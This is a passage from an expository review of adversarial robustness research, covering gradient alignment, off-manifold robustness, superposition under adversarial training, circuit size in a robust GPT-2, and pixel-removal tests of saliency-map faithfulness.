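The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. For a given image, alignment is greatest when the gradient is a multiple of the image, in which case a plot of the gradient looks like the image or its negative.

In a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, alignment equals the distance from x to the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest change that flips the answer. For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. With weights (1, 0), its score is 3, and a change of length 3 brings the score to zero. With weights (3, 4), which point in the same direction as the input, an attacker needs a change of length 5, and no other weights make this distance larger. The most robust linear classifier for a single input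 therefore has a gradient that is a scaled copy of that input.

A similar equality holds for some deep networks. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero between layers. If such a network has no constant terms, doubling the input doubles every score, and each score equals the inner product of the input and that score's gradient. Alignment, calculated for the difference between the top score and its closest rival, then equals a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. Real networks have constant terms, which turn the equality into an upper bound that may be loose.

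Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on networks made robust by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient, not by adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of the penalty. On both datasets, median alignment rose with median robustness, although it eventually levelled off on MNIST.

Robustness and alignment were less consistently linked for individual images. On MNIST, the images that were hardest to attack also had the most aligned gradients, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation in any of the networks. The median inner product of image and gradient was near zero there, so the gradient pointed away from the photograph about as often as towards it. The rise in alignment only reflected a wider spread of these values. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the ImageNet networks being far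 from linear, though the more robust ones behaved more like linear classifiers. Alignment's share of the upper bound on their robustness grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of what people see. It changes with the zero point of the colour scale. In MNIST images the background is zero, so the gradient there adds nothing to the inner product, even where the absence of ink helps identify the digit.

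*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. It proves that a classifier whose score gradients at each training example are all multiples of that example has the lowest training loss under a limit on the size of its gradients and constant terms. Such a classifier also has the greatest local robustness, provided that the constant terms are not too large compared with the gradients. The result applies to data on which the classifier can change its loss for one example without affecting the others, and the proof does not assume that the data are images.

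A robust image classifier works like a set of templates, one per training example. In experiments by Walker and colleagues, adding altered copies of the training images weakened the alignment between gradients and training images on MNIST, while larger networks showed more of it on CIFAR-10. A gradient that copies a training image may therefore be a sign that the network has stored the image, and doesn't necessarily mean that it has learned what the class looks like.

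### Directions in which photographs vary

The gradient could also be readable without copying the image, as long as it points towards other plausible images. Nearly all possible arrays of pixels look like static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible arrays. Researchers often picture that part as a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Most small changes to a photograph of a dog lead off this surface, but a few lead along it to other photographs, such as one with the ear a little lower.

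Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, split the gradient into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. Let f be one of the network's outputs and u a very small random change, with u_off its part at right angles to the surface. They prove that:

$$\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}\;=\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}$$

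The left side is the share of the gradient that points off the surface. The right side is the share of the network's response to noise that comes from off-surface noise. If the gradient's part along the surface has length 3 and its off-surface part has length 4, the off-surface share is 4²/(3² + 4²), or 64%, and a plot of the gradient would be mostly static. If training cuts the off-surface part to 1 and leaves the other part unchanged, the share falls to 10%. Srinivas and colleagues call a network with a low off-surface share "off-manifold robust".

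The theorem does not explain why training cuts one part more than the other. Noise and gradient penalties treat all directions alike, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that the ordinary loss, which is also part of the training objective, does not. The training images all lie on the surface, so the network needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart, but it can lose sensitivity in other directions without misclassifying any training image. This argument is exact for linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. The weights are then a combination of the training inputs, so changing an input at right angles to all of them does not affect the output. For deep networks the argument remains a hypothesis, which Srinivas and colleagues tested by experiment.

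Researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing or ℓ₂ adversarial training, each at many strengths. To estimate the surface around each image, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short list of numbers and reconstructs them. They measured readability by how closely a gradient resembled the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more probable. They scored the resemblance with a formula that tracks people's judgements of similarity fairly well, but no one judged the gradients themselves.

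Without robust training, the networks reacted more strongly to noise off the surface than to noise along it. Stronger robust training reduced the reaction to off-surface noise, left the reaction to noise along the surface about the same, and made the gradients more like the diffusion model's. Past a certain point, the networks also stopped reacting to changes along the surface. Their accuracy then fell steeply and their gradients became less readable again. All three training methods produced this pattern, so moderately robust networks have the most readable gradients.

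Srinivas and colleagues also offer an explanation for why gradients highlight the object rather than the whole scene. They prove that the best possible classifier has a gradient of zero on any part of the image that is independent of the class. To test whether robust networks come closer to this, they added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction. A standard network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. The explanation doesn't apply when the background helps to predict the class, which is likely in a dataset with many varied classes.

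This account is hard to reconcile with the evidence for useful non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues taught a network to classify real photographs from tiny patterns alone. Real photographs must therefore vary at least slightly along those patterns, so strictly speaking the patterns lie along the surface. An autoencoder that compresses heavily probably discards them. If so, some of the noise that Srinivas and colleagues counted as off the surface contained useful patterns, and robust training removed sensitivity to these as well as to meaningless static. Adversarial training can remove useful features that lie along the surface, as it does in the linear case. The weak values in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues vary in every direction, so no direction is off the surface, yet adversarial training still drops them.

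### Training for readable gradients

Readable gradients might in turn make a classifier robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training networks to have readable gradients without using any perturbed images. They added a term to the ordinary loss that compares the gradient of each class score with a target direction. The term depends only on the angle between the two, so it does not directly reward small gradients.

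The targets were meant to point towards the class. The simplest target for "horse" is one fixed photograph of a horse minus the current image. Two others replace the fixed photograph, one with the average of all horse images and the other with the horse image most similar to the current image. The most elaborate target comes from diffusion models. It is the change that would make the image more typical of horses minus the change that would make it more typical of images in general.

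The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack was AutoAttack, with an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 or an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | ℓ₂ attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target: one fixed image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Target: class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Target: most similar image | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
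| Target: diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, ℓ₂ | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Every target made the network much more robust than ordinary training did. Giving the gradient term more weight made the network more robust and its gradients more recognisable, as judged by eye from large targeted changes. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion target beat ℓ∞ adversarial training, with 43.53% accuracy against 28.30% under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it did worse under the ℓ∞ attack, with 8.24% against 14.63%.

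These networks became robust because training changed their gradients, but it is less clear that readability was the cause. The target "fixed horse minus current image" barely changes when the current image changes slightly. Gradients that match it well must therefore vary smoothly from one image to the next, and this smoothness alone could make a network robust. A useful control would replace the horse with a fixed noise pattern, which would give an equally smooth target that people can't interpret.

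Readable gradients can't guarantee robustness. Adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradient of each score but leaves every probability, and every successful attack, unchanged. Etmann and colleagues make the related point that only differences between the scores determine the classifier's decision.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, approached the question from the other side, by controlling the size of the gradient and leaving its direction free. They trained a Swin Transformer, a recent architecture for images, on unperturbed ImageNet photographs with this objective:

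$$0.8\,L\;+\;1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

The constant σ = 0.225 corrects for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Apart from the constants, the second term is the dual-norm penalty for an ℓ∞ attack.

With ε = 4/255, the network trained with the penalty classified 77.78% of clean images correctly and 51.58% under AutoAttack, compared with 77.20% and 56.12% for adversarial training. Under an attack with a limit of 1/255, the two networks were nearly equal, at 72.04% and 72.46%. The penalty thus gave more than 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in about 63% of the computing time per batch. Its gradients also resembled the photographs, much as they do after adversarial training, though the objective had no term for this resemblance.

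Gradient penalties had previously worked poorly on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the improvement to smooth activation functions, which modern transformers use instead of ReLU. Smoothness likely helps because the penalty limits the network's slope only at the training image itself. The slope of ReLU jumps at zero, so a network that uses it may be much steeper a short distance away. With a smooth function, nearby slopes tend to be similar.

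Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the method of Ganz and colleagues brought only small benefits on TinyImageNet. But they also trained an ImageNet network to concentrate its gradient on the edges in each photograph, without explicitly penalizing the gradient's size, and this improved robustness significantly. People can read an edge map, so this is fairly good evidence, on a large dataset, that training a network to have readable gradients can make it robust. The gradient may still have become smaller as a side effect, in which case its size would again be part of the explanation.

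On balance, shrinking the gradient is enough to produce both robustness and readable gradients in at least some networks. Improving the gradient's direction also helps robustness, but no experiment here separates the effect of the gradient's readability from that of its smoothness or size.

### Away from real photographs

These explanations all concern the gradient at or near a real photograph. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied a network's behaviour over the whole space of possible images, using the images they made from pure noise, described earlier. Their main measure of how many dimensions these images fill is the participation ratio, which equals k if the images vary equally in k directions and is lower if a few directions dominate.

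Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, from almost the full 3,072 for a standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones. That is still far higher than for photographs of a single class. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension. However, they come from a public collection by many research groups and differ in more than robustness, so the correlation alone does not establish a cause.

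If the images that a network calls "cat" spread in almost every direction, some of them will lie close to any given picture, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach one. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this distance for a simplified region, an ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images. The squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about (3,072 − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. It falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. Real networks showed the same trend.

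Few of the images were recognisable, even for robust networks. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with dimensions between 80 and 140. Another, with 60.04%, produced a recognisable dog and horse. A third, with 43.21%, produced no recognisable images, and its classes had dimensions from 1,397 to 3,016. This third network is roughly as robust as the original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

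A network can resist many attacks on real photographs and still be confident that static is a cat. This is consistent with off-manifold robustness, which concerns only small steps away from photographs. The stopping rule also affects whether images made from noise become recognisable. Salvatore and colleagues stopped as soon as the network was confident enough, whereas Engstrom and colleagues, who got recognisable images, matched a whole representation over thousands of steps.

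### Which steps depend on images

Much of the mathematics applies to any input made of real numbers. The dual-norm penalty needs only an attacker who can change the numbers by small amounts. The link between robustness and alignment in a linear classifier holds for any vector, and so does the formula for the distance to an ellipsoid. The theorem on off-manifold robustness also requires data that lie on a smooth surface. Walker and colleagues point out that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, have no such surface.

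In the linear case, adversarial training keeps the inputs whose link with the label is stronger than ε, but the mathematics does not guarantee that people can read the patterns that remain. For photographs, researchers choose ε so that people hardly notice the adversarial change to the image, and the remaining patterns tend to be large shapes and strong contrasts, which are visible to people. Their readability depends on human vision and the statistics of photographs, so it could be lost with a different ε or a different scale for the inputs.

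People can also read these gradients because a gradient over pixels is itself a picture. People can recognise a dog from its outline even if the colours are wrong or light and dark are reversed. This is probably why the ImageNet gradients of Etmann and colleagues looked like the photographs, even though the inner product between gradient and photograph was close to zero on average.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that certain gradients lie along the surface of the data, but their explanation also assumes that people will find such gradients meaningful. This hypothesis is plausible for photographs, since moving along the surface changes things like the position of an ear or the length of a leg, but it needs separate evidence for other kinds of data.

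## Does adversarial training make features inside the network easier to separate?

An input gradient shows which pixels affect the output, but not how the network stores the patterns it detects. Engstrom and colleagues could match some individual numbers in a robust network's representation to recognisable patterns, but could rarely do so for a standard network. One proposed explanation is that many features overlap in a standard network's representation and that adversarial training reduces this overlap. Experiments on small artificial models support this explanation. Overlap is hard to measure in larger networks, and by one measure adversarial training sometimes increases it.

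### Three features in two dimensions

A layer that outputs two numbers has two dimensions, so it can represent at most two features as directions at right angles to each other. A third feature's direction has to overlap with at least one of the others. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when most features are absent from most inputs.

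Suppose a layer with two neurons stores the features "fur", "wheels" and "water" in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Water | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The layer multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature in the image and adds the results. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the inner product of this sum with the feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. An image that contains only fur, at strength 1, produces the representation (1, 0). The reading for fur is then 1. Wheels and water each give −0.5, which becomes 0, so all three readings are correct. If the image contains both fur and wheels at strength 1, the representation is (0.5, 0.87) and each of them reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The extra feature therefore causes errors only when features occur together.

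The neurons are now hard to interpret individually. The second neuron's output rises with wheels and falls with water, so no single label describes it. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

Overlap also helps an attacker. Suppose an attacker can change the strength of each feature by 0.1 in the image that contains only fur. If fur had a dimension to itself, its reading could fall only to 0.9. In the crowded layer, the attacker can lower fur by 0.1 and raise wheels and water by 0.1 each. Each increase takes another 0.05 off the reading for fur, so it falls to 0.8.

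The damage grows with the number of overlapping features. If an attacker can change the input by at most ε in ℓ₂ norm, the largest possible change in a feature's reading, before the step that removes negative values, is ε times the length of the vector of that feature's overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself. For fur, this vector is (1, −0.5, −0.5), which has length 1.22. If a layer of d dimensions stores n features as unit vectors, the root mean square of these lengths is at least √(n/d). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the minimum is about 2.2, compared with 1 for features that do not overlap.

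### Overlap in artificial models

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks that squeeze a list of feature strengths x through a narrow layer and try to rebuild it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the constants in b can suppress small errors. The data are random numbers, so the experimenters know what every feature is. With two dimensions and five features of different importance, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

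Elhage and colleagues then attacked these toy networks with changes a tenth as long as the average input vector. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input. They were reluctant to extend the result to real networks, where adversarial examples have other plausible explanations.

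In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 models with 100 features and 20 dimensions on data in which features were present between 10% and 100% of the time. They then repeated the training with half of the loss computed on attacked inputs. For the same data, the adversarially trained models stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair whose feature overlaps they compared directly, the average overlap was about twice as large in the standard model as in the adversarially trained one.

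The amount of superposition does not fully determine how vulnerable a model is. Robust models often resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, and vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the same number of features can be arranged in ways that make a model more or less vulnerable.

A model can reduce superposition by dropping features. To test which ones are dropped, Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of model but made 30 features strong, multiplying their values by 6, and 70 weak, multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. At two of those levels, ordinary training kept all 100 features.

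Elimadi treats the weak features as the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but the experiment's design nearly guarantees this match. The attack limit, a tenth of the average input length, is about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore change any weak feature by several times its maximum value, so a model gains little by storing it, much as a robust linear classifier gains nothing from inputs weaker than ε. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training made a consistent difference. The experiment shows how adversarial training could reduce superposition, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in networks trained on photographs.

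Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) had earlier proposed a related mechanism in *Feature Purification*. They argued that ordinary training leaves small mixtures of many features in each neuron's weights, and that adversarial training removes these mixtures. This could make neurons easier to interpret even if the network kept all its features.

### Do attacks on image classifiers use the overlap?

If overlap causes vulnerability, we should be able to predict an attack from the directions in which a network stores its features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) first tested this on an artificial task. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

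For such a network, they prove that the ℓ₂ attack that most raises the score of class t relative to class s is proportional to:

$$W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

The matrix W_e maps the input to the layer's activations, and w_t and w_s are the directions the network uses to compute the scores of the two classes. The attack changes each input feature in proportion to how well its direction lines up with the difference between w_t and w_s. It therefore changes even evidence for an unrelated class if the direction of that evidence overlaps with this difference.

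PGD found nearly the same attacks without using the formula. The cosine similarity between its changes and the predicted ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and random ones about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. In this task, superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, and removing it eliminates them.

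The results were less clear for real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and three other sets of photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. Attacks also changed the scores of classes other than their source and target. One that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car", for example, lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The researchers compared these side effects with the ones the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class.

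Overlap between classes explains the attacks best in networks with a 2-dimensional layer, but few people would use these networks because their clean accuracy was only 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for 10 dimensions. A wide layer can also behave like a narrow one. In networks without the extra layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

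Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition can cause adversarial examples but is not necessary for them. They looked mainly at class directions, because these can be read from the last layer's weights. They left the effect of adversarial training to later work.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers don't have a list of the features in a real network's hidden layers, so to calculate overlaps they first estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on one layer's representations. The autoencoder turns each representation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the representation by multiplying each number by a learned direction and adding the results. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and limits how many of the numbers are nonzero, or their total size. Researchers treat each learned direction as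 a feature. For the layer with two neurons, a successful sparse autoencoder would produce three numbers, one each for fur, wheels and water.

The result depends on the autoencoder's settings. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several, so the number of features it finds depends on its size as well as on the network. Comparisons between two networks are more reliable if researchers use the same settings for both.

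Gorton and Lewis used this method on four ImageNet networks, one trained in the standard way and three trained adversarially with ℓ₂ limits of 1, 3 and 5. They allowed the autoencoder 8, 16 or 32 active features. With the same number of active features, it reconstructed the representations of more robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They call the networks ResNet-18, but the layer widths they give, from 256 to 2,048, are those of ResNet-50.

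At least one other change could reduce the error, although they say they know of none. Robust networks ignore much of the fine detail in a photograph, so their representations may vary in fewer ways. That would make them easier to rebuild even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

A second test compared the number of active autoencoder features for clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as we would expect if an attack works by switching on many overlapping features at once. However, the one-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. An autoencoder may also respond to any unfamiliar image with more active features, so random changes of the same size would be a useful control.

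### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a network uses its features instead of how well the autoencoder rebuilds the representation. If pᵢ is feature i's share of all the activity in the autoencoder, the number of effective features is:

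$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has a 70% share and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6, because the network relies mostly on one of them. Dividing this effective count, F, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer stores more effective features than it has neurons. In artificial models whose true overlaps were known, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

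One study trained networks with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the number of classes and the network size. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to twofold. With all ten classes, it generally reduced the number, by up to 60%. The reduction was stronger on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, whose images are easier to classify.

Network size had the opposite effect. In networks with a single hidden layer, trained on MNIST, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in those with 8 neurons, regardless of the number of classes, and increased it in those with 512, even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. This growth disappeared when Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a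 quarter of its width.

They conclude that the direction of the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some features. This ratio doesn't explain every result. In tasks with three classes, training with a limit of 0.1 increased the number of effective features, but training with a limit of 0.3 reduced it.

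This may reconcile the results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and probably leaves a network little spare capacity. The two groups also measured different things. The number of effective features can rise because a network uses the same features more evenly, even if the angles between them stay the same, so a higher count isn't direct evidence of more overlap. The autoencoder's error doesn't measure angles either.

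Bereska and colleagues did not measure interpretability, but their results make it less likely that robust networks are interpretable because they contain fewer features. Engstrom and colleagues got similar images from robust networks trained on the full ImageNet and on its nine-class version. If the number of classes matters as much as it did in the smaller networks, adversarial training may well have changed the number of features differently in the two. Interpretability may depend more on which kinds of features remain than on how many.

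### Fewer features, but not always a smaller circuit

To understand a network, we need to know how it combines its features as well as how to separate them. A circuit is a set of connections between a network's components that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested whether a network with simpler representations also has smaller circuits, using text instead of images.

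Elimadi took copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and trained them further on the same billion tokens of web text, one in the ordinary way and six with PGD attacks on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The main comparison is between the ordinary copy and the most robust of the six. The task used to find a circuit was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to" with the right name. The ordinary copy gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.6% of cases, and the robust copy did so in 99.4%.

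A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust model's representations with 2.65% lower error than the ordinary model's. At the relevant words, 1,196 autoencoder features were active in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. Elimadi needed 276 features to account for 90% of the total attribution in the robust model, compared with 343 in the ordinary one.

To find the circuit, Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by estimated importance, kept only the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the signals in the rest with signals from a sentence with the two names swapped. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the circuit recovers. It is 0% when the signals in every connection are replaced and 100% for the full model. The table shows the smallest number of connections tested that reached each level of faithfulness.

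| Model | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model had a clear advantage only at the highest levels. At 95%, its circuit contained about 6% of all connections, compared with about half for the ordinary model. Elimadi roughly doubled the number of connections from one test to the next, so the ordinary model could actually need anywhere from 4 to 16 times as many connections as the robust one at that level. At 85%, the two models needed the same number despite the difference in features. At 70%, the ordinary model needed fewer, though Elimadi considers results below 85% too incomplete to count as circuits.

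The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other adversarially trained copies and in a pair of models trained on a different collection of web text. On a second task, choosing a year later than a given one, the robust model also needed fewer connections to reach 95%. But it had become worse at the task, so its circuit may be smaller because it does less.

The smaller circuits might partly reflect the method used to find them. Elimadi estimated the importance of connections from gradients, and these estimates are more accurate when a model responds smoothly to changes. Adversarial training tends to make models smoother, so the ranking may have been better for the robust model even if both models use the same number of connections. Ranking a sample of connections by the effect of replacing each one's signal separately would help determine whether the robust model's circuits are smaller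 or just easier to find.

Elimadi also measured how quickly the variation in a model's representations falls off from the most important direction to the least, and found that it falls off faster in more robust models. Elimadi presents this as confirmation, without an autoencoder, that the representations are simpler. The finding also supports the other explanation of the ImageNet results, because representations that vary mainly in a few directions are easier for an autoencoder to rebuild, whether or not their features overlap less.

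Neither Elimadi nor the groups that studied artificial models and image networks asked people what the separated features meant. The robust GPT-2 has 26% fewer features to examine for the name task, but each could be as hard to understand as before.

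## Are explanations of robust image classifiers more faithful, or only clearer?

A saliency map can be sharp without being accurate. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, give the example of guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each layer when calculating the gradient. Its maps are crisp, but other researchers proved that the method partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of the network's decision.

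Raw gradients don't have this defect, but people usually assume that the network relied on the pixels that appear bright, and a gradient doesn't guarantee that. To test this, researchers remove those pixels and measure how the network's output changes.

### Removing pixels without retraining

The Deletion test blanks out pixels from highest attribution to lowest and tracks the network's confidence in its original answer. If the attribution map is faithful, confidence should drop sharply early on, giving a small area under the confidence curve. The Insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

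These tests can disagree about robust networks. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), for example, a standard and a robust ResNet both produced poor maps for an image labelled "drumstick". Deletion favoured the robust network, with an area of 0.01 compared with 0.03, while Insertion favoured the standard one. The tests disagreed in the same way on an image of an apron, with a different architecture and attribution method.

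A difference in confidence alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a standard network starts at a confidence of 0.95 and a robust one at 0.50, and their maps are equally good, so both average 20% of their starting confidence during Deletion and 70% during Insertion. The robust network would then look better on Deletion, with an area of 0.10 compared with 0.19, but worse on Insertion, with 0.35 compared with about 0.67.

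Blanked-out images are also unlike anything in the training data, the same problem that affects word-removal tests for text. A test called ROAD reduces this problem by filling each gap with a noisy estimate based on the surrounding pixels. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used ROAD to compare standard networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added smoothing step. It tested them on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table gives the average drop in the network's output as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. An explanation counts as more faithful when the drop is larger.

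| Attribution | Dataset | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gradient | CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Gradient | ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | ImageNette | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

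Adversarial training without smoothing made the raw gradients much clearer but hardly changed their scores. It raised the scores of integrated gradients on two of the three datasets. The ImageNette results are weak evidence about robust networks, because the adversarially trained network there classified only 12.2% of images correctly under attack.

### Retraining on the remaining pixels

Another way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train a new network on them. In remove and retrain (ROAR), a method by Sara Hooker and colleagues, the experimenter blanks out the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its test accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall sharply. Keep and retrain (KAR) blanks out the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a good ranking should reduce accuracy as little as possible.

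Kim and colleagues applied both tests to CIFAR-10 networks trained against attacks of many strengths. They blanked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels, trained three new networks for each fraction, and compared the results with those for a random ranking. Gradients generally scored better in networks trained against stronger attacks, but this did not hold under KAR for the raw gradient of networks trained against ℓ₂ attacks. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave better scores than the gradient alone.

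The scores also fell almost steadily as accuracy on clean images rose, which Kim and colleagues describe as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Attack strength affects both quantities, so this may not be a separate trend. It doesn't show that accurate networks must have uninformative gradients. Their standard network reached only 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the relationship could be different in better networks.

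As accuracy rose, adversarial training with ℓ₂ attacks preserved the ROAR scores better, while training with ℓ∞ attacks preserved the KAR scores better. Kim and colleagues infer that gradients are better for finding important pixels after ℓ₂ training and unimportant ones after ℓ∞ training. This seems consistent with the sparser gradients that ℓ∞ training produces.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made the comparison stricter. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then trained one new network on only the top k% of pixels and another on only the bottom k%. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the first network's test accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels with small gradients were more useful than those with large ones.

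Standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores when k was below about 40%. Robust ResNets had positive scores, which rose with the attack limit used in training. The result held for three other architectures on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the pixels left, the standard versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while those trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 6/255 scored about 15.

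Results were more mixed for simpler networks without convolutions. The gradients of standard networks beat a random ranking on photographs of house numbers but not on Fashion-MNIST, while those of robust networks did well on both. When Shah and colleagues skipped the retraining, even the standard networks passed, so the choice of test can change the conclusion.

Retraining has its own weakness, because it uses the new network's accuracy as a proxy for the original network's behaviour. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume both networks learn the same features. They also note that the test fails completely if every pixel is negative for one class and positive for the other, because any few pixels are then enough to identify the class and no ranking can do better than another.

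Standard image classifiers may come fairly close to this case. Ilyas and colleagues showed that they can learn from faint patterns, which may spread over most of an image. Removing the most important pixels would then leave plenty of the pattern for a new network to learn, so even a perfectly faithful ranking could score near zero. Robust networks may therefore score better partly because they use features concentrated in fewer places. Redundancy doesn't easily explain the negative scores, though.

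### Images with a known informative region

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST to check their results without these assumptions. The experimenters know where the useful information is in each image. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

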